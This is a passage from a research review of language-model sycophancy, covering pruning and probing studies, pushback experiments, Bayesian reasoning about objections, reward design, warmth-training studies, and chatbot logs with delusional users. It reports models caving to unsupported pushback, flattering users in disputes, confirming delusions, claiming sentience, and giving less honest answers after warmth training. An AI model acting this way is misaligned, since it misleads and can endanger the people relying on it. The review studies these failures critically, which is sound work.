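| Mistral-7B | 60.9 | 27.4 | 35.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 79.6 |

After plain fine-tuning on examples of disagreement, models rejected more than half of these corrections. There is no figure for the untrained models without the step-by-step prompt, so it isn't clear how much of this resistance came from training. A high acceptance rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that accepted every suggestion would also have one. Models given the step-by-step prompt accepted most corrections, but they also gave in to most wrong challenges in the earlier tests. SMART was the only method in the table that did well on both kinds of test.

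### Whether yielding and updating share a mechanism

Ma, Zou and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out why yielding to pressure and responding to evidence are hard to separate. They estimated how much each neuron and attention head moved the model between the right and wrong answers, both under pressure and after evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons were the same in both cases, depending on the model, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The average shift in the models' activations was also in a similar direction in both cases.

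The similar directions are weak evidence. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, first found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for caving and self-correction (1 means identical), but withdrew the result because shuffling the labels produced similarities of 0.6 to 0.9. The overlapping neurons are more convincing, but some may just help the model choose between answers, whatever the reason.

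Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a stronger test in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that sycophancy is a form of in-context updating (revising an answer because of information in the prompt) in which the model relies too heavily on a user's unsupported claim. Using only examples of sycophancy, they identified 1,000 weights that supported it but mattered little to ordinary answers, and set them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to pushback 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had no effect.

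The model also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and other reliable sources, even when they gave the right answer. Its general abilities barely changed, and it could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the damage was specific to how it handled claims about the answer. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all, so training may be able to separate them.

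### Giving the model room to reconsider

In the pruning experiments, the model had to reply with a single letter, which may make the two behaviours look more closely linked than they are in ordinary use. Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. All figures except the token limits are percentages or percentage points.

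| Model and test | Token limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
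| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

Longer replies greatly increased self-correction but affected caving much less. A benchmark that cuts replies short could therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it would be in use. Longer replies also weakened the link between the two behaviours inside the models. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would drop, but only when replies were short.

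Whether pushback helps overall depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on academic subjects, that threshold is 76%, and the model's initial accuracy was 66%. A model with the same c and k but an initial accuracy of 95% would lose about 11 points. More accurate models therefore need to be more selective about which corrections they accept to avoid losing accuracy when users push back.

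Larger models differ in whether they check their work when a user objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared replies to arithmetic problems with and without a user's objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without an objection, but in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite objections tested. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion.

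Reasoning doesn't always protect a model, though. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12,165 questions based on real searches. When a user stated a false belief, answers that had been "uncertain" were more likely to become wrong if reasoning was on. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's "uncertain" answers became wrong.

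### When a user's word is evidence

Unsupported yielding sounds like an error by definition, but a bare objection can carry information. A reasonable listener would ask how much more often people object to wrong answers than to right ones. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

odds of being wrong after the objection = odds before × P(objection if wrong) / P(objection if right)

Suppose users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 4. A model that was 60% sure of its answer should then lower its confidence to 27%. A model that was 95% sure should lower its confidence to 83% but keep its answer.

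In Lee's experiment, the user objected to every answer, so the ratio was 1 and an objection carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. The models still corrected many of their mistakes, because the objection prompted them to check. Rechecking an answer after an objection can therefore be worthwhile even when the objection itself is not a good reason to change it.

A model should also consider what the user could know. Users are usually the best source on their own symptoms and on what they meant by a question. But a user's belief that antibiotics cure flu is very weak evidence, because many people hold this false belief, and repeating it more forcefully adds almost no further evidence. A laboratory report showing a bacterial infection would be a good reason for the model to change its advice about that user's illness, but not its view that antibiotics don't cure flu.

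*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to distinguish responding to evidence from deferring to the user. It compares how far a model's stated probability moves when the user holds a belief with how far it moves when a third party holds the same belief. It also measures whether each shift brings the model closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that frontier models adopted false claims more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, and sided with a credible source over the user when the two disagreed. But the models followed the user's bare claim more often than the same claim from an unnamed third party, which suggests some extra deference to the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, so they don't seem to agree merely to please whoever is reading. Preference tuning could still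 be a cause, because a habit learned from raters could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

The same study shows how a low sycophancy score can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a reliable source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. System prompts that warned only about deferring to users also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

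### What a reward needs to teach selectivity

A reward for the right final answer can teach a model to weigh objections if no simpler rule works. Training conversations should therefore include both correct and mistaken users who use the same wording and sound equally confident. Some should offer sound evidence, some false or irrelevant evidence, and some none. But rewarding a model equally for accepting valid objections and rejecting invalid ones doesn't guarantee that it will do both equally well, as the Self-Disagreement results showed.

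The mix of training conversations also affects whether a model accepts corrections. A model rewarded for final accuracy learns to trust an objection given without reasons about as much as is warranted by how often such objections were right in training. If users in the training data are almost always wrong, the model will learn to ignore them. To choose the mix, developers would need to estimate from real conversations how often users' objections are right, and on which subjects.

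A reward that counts only whether a model kept or changed its answer also can't train it to lower its confidence from 95% to 83%. Applying the Brier score to the model's confidence before and after the objection could do this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether an update was warranted should depend on the support available at the time, since credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. The Brier score fits this standard on average, although it will still penalise some reasonable updates.

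Finally, the reward must be higher for a correct answer than for a vague one. When Liu, Li and colleagues told models to judge independently of the user, Qwen became more accurate, but DeepSeek and Doubao did not. With reasoning off, those two models often replaced correct answers with "uncertain". A reward that only penalised agreement with false beliefs would score that as an improvement.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced debates come closest to this mixture, but they cover only trivia. They don't test whether a model can tell a sound document from a misleading one, which it would need to do when a user shares a leaflet or web page in a conversation about medicine.

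## Whether users want to be corrected, and what it does for them

A model that weighs evidence well will do little good if people stop using it because they dislike being contradicted. In experiments, people rated an agreeable assistant slightly higher than a disapproving one and said they were more likely to return to it. But the agreeable assistant also left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. There is much less evidence about how correction affects people over weeks or months.

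### How agreement affects people in a dispute

The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. One dispute began when the person announced a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had just had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticised it.

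In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions as justified in some conversations and as unjustified in others, whatever the user had done. They told it to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, trying to make things better or changing one's behaviour.

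| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each participant saw a randomly assigned reply, so the replies caused these differences. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. This may be because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view much less often.

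A friendlier style did not change how much the replies affected people's judgment. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more, and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. This is good evidence that people like approval, but weaker evidence that they dislike being corrected. The experiments compared automatic approval with automatic disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much approval raised people's certainty and how much criticism lowered it.

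Another limitation of the live conversations is that the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving model condemned some people who may have done nothing wrong. Those people had good reason to trust it less. Even so, the reported differences imply that participants rated its replies about 5 out of 7 for quality and their likelihood of returning about 4.7, above the midpoint of the scale. A model that criticised only people who deserved it, and explained why, might have scored higher.

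### What the 49% figure means

Cheng and colleagues also compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. They write in their abstract that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated the figure as a percentage. But the data in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title show that the gap is in percentage points. In replies that took a clear side on general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39.1% of the time and the models 87.4% on average, with a range of 77% to 94%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 points.

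This comparison leaves out replies that took no clear side, which made up 57 to 86% of replies, depending on the model. When those replies are included, people explicitly endorsed the user's action 12% of the time, and the models did so 11 to 40% of the time. Nine of the 11 models still endorsed the user's action clearly more often than people did, while the other two did so about as often or slightly less. The human advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

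The models also often sided with users who were more clearly at fault. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, they took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

### What happens when developers make a model warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendly tone makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the new replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

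| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages over all the models and tests. The average for plain questions is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract, and the other three averages are near the bottom of that range. Sadness had the largest effect of any single cue, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

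The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives an example of such an error. Most models will reply that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm model might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". A frightened person who acted on that could lose valuable time.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. To check whether any fine-tuning would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on cold (direct, concise and unemotional) versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth seems to have caused most of the increase in errors, at least in those three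 models.

### Whether warmth has to reduce accuracy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They point out that the training data were casual conversations and the tests were mostly factual questions, so fine-tuning might reduce accuracy whatever the tone of the replies. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

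| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| Medical exam questions | 64 | 59 | 59 |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount either way, so warmth did not cause the losses in these models. Both studies may be right, because they tested models of different sizes. The cold models that kept their accuracy had at least 32 billion parameters. Small models may lose accuracy after any fine-tuning on casual conversation, while larger ones lose it mainly when the replies are warm. Training a large model on the original replies would test this, but neither team did. Cold replies are also an imperfect comparison, because a direct style might itself improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from fine-tuning.

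Shi and colleagues then used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests more closely. With these examples, warm replies lowered average accuracy on the same three tests by no more than about 1 point. But average honesty on the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 50% to 35%, and all three models got worse. When the tone instead depended on the task, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to people in distress, the average was 52%. Warmth in every reply therefore reduced honesty even when the training data suited the tests, which the paper's title plays down.

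Neither kind of training reduced sycophancy much. On a test of whether models side with a user's stated views, all three models did so more than 90% of the time before training and at least 90% of the time afterwards.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error might be linked. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on their conversations may learn both habits. Raters may also reward warmth more than correctness. In either case, the link would come from the training data, and developers could weaken it by adding examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. None of these studies tested that remedy.

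*FIGS* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy without penalising empathy, shows that writing such examples is at least possible. It uses 50 pairs of replies that share the same warm opening and the same reasoning but reach different conclusions. In one pair, both replies acknowledge how stressful it is to protect a newborn during flu season, but only one agrees with the parent without checking whether the facts justify it. Such pairs could also serve as DPO training data. Because the two replies are equally warm, a model could learn to prefer the sounder conclusion without learning to be cold.

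The same is true of the request for antibiotics. Replying "You sound miserable, and I'd want this over with too, but antibiotics don't work on flu" is as kind as agreeing and more useful.

### Users with delusional beliefs

Agreement may do the most harm to people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford, examines 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

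*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of research on such cases, reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs were sycophantic. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), some of the users lost relationships or careers, and one died by suicide.

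The logs can't establish whether agreement caused the harm. The study by Moore and colleagues selected people because they had suffered harm, and it had no comparison group of similar people whose chatbots had challenged them. Stronger delusions could also explain the longer conversations, since someone with a stronger delusion might write more and draw out more agreement.

Other evidence has similar problems. Augustin and colleagues describe a published case in which a patient relapsed after returning to a chatbot, but the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, but the estimate doesn't show how many would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement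 and personalised replies gradually amplify a false belief, but they treat this as a hypothesis.

Simulations can show more clearly what makes a model go along with a delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 fictional users from real case reports and had a language model play each one. Each user had two versions, one distressed and delusional and the other only distressed. The table gives the share of replies to delusional users that confirmed the delusion to some degree.

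| Model | Replies confirming the delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Three smaller open models | 53 to 61% |

The weaker models could still recognise distress in delusional users, but were much less likely to refer them to help. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B treated self-harm as a danger when the user was distressed but not delusional, and as meaningful when it was part of a delusion. These failures depended on how far a model had accepted the user's premises, not on how much sympathy it expressed. This is more evidence that warmth and agreement can be separated.

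Telling a model to look for delusional beliefs and plan its response made it confirm fewer delusions, although it still referred delusional users for help less often than users who were only distressed. Telling it to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often it confirmed delusions.

None of this shows that challenging a delusion helps the person who holds it, because a simulated user can't recover or get worse. Aquilina and colleagues explain that psychiatrists acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the belief behind it, and question the belief only carefully, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage trust. The therapies behind the earlier argument for confrontational AI depend on a similar balance between support and challenge.

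There is better evidence that challenging ordinary false beliefs can change them. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But most people who believe conspiracy theories do not have a psychotic illness, so the result may not apply to delusions.

### What developers aim for and how their models score

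Developers say they want models that are both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI also tells its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. Anthropic warns against sycophancy, and against encouraging people to rely on Claude too much, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

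Tests by outside researchers suggest that progress has been uneven. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that when GPT-5 took a clear side in response to a request for advice, it endorsed the user's action 90.9% of the time, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 91.3%. GPT-5 did better on statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. It explicitly endorsed about 4% of these actions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, mainly because it took a clear side much less often.

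The newer GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed delusions in the simulations, but it might still flatter someone about a quarrel with a friend. Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests of how readily models adopt a user's suggestions.

### Whether people leave models that contradict them

The commercial argument against correction is that customers will leave an assistant that tells them they are wrong for a rival that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it "drives engagement", and call for regulators to require audits before release. In a report by the public radio station WYSU (2026), the computer scientist Ishtiaque Ahmed, who was not involved in the study, compares sycophantic AI to social media and its "addictive, personalized feedback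 loops".

But the experiments measured what people said they would do, minutes after a single exchange. They did not check whether anyone came back.

The closest evidence from everyday use is an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Tahseen summarises in *When AI Colludes*, an article in a mental health journal. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, these received a thumbs-up more often than others. This supports part of the commercial argument, because a developer that trained on such ratings would reinforce the harmful replies. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time. A thumbs-up also doesn't show that someone would have stopped using the model if it had disagreed.

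The same doubt applies to the longer conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs. Someone who spends hours discussing a delusion with a chatbot is engaged, but may later stop using it altogether. People who join a support group for those harmed by chatbots might well do so.

Other evidence suggests that people tolerate correction and sometimes prefer it. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2023 study generally preferred corrections with explanations to persuasive flattery. Flattery can also hurt a company commercially, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

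People may also want different things from different conversations. Someone who asks about a medicine usually wants the right answer, while someone describing a quarrel may want support. The commercial argument is therefore stronger for companion apps than for assistants used for work or health questions, where users are more likely to notice a confident mistake later.

A developer could test the argument by randomly giving some users a model that corrects them only when they are wrong, kindly and with reasons, and giving others a more agreeable model. After several months, the developer could compare how many people in each group were still using the model and how well their decisions had turned out. Companies already try new models on small groups of users, so they would mainly need to run the trial for longer and measure more than whether people like the model.
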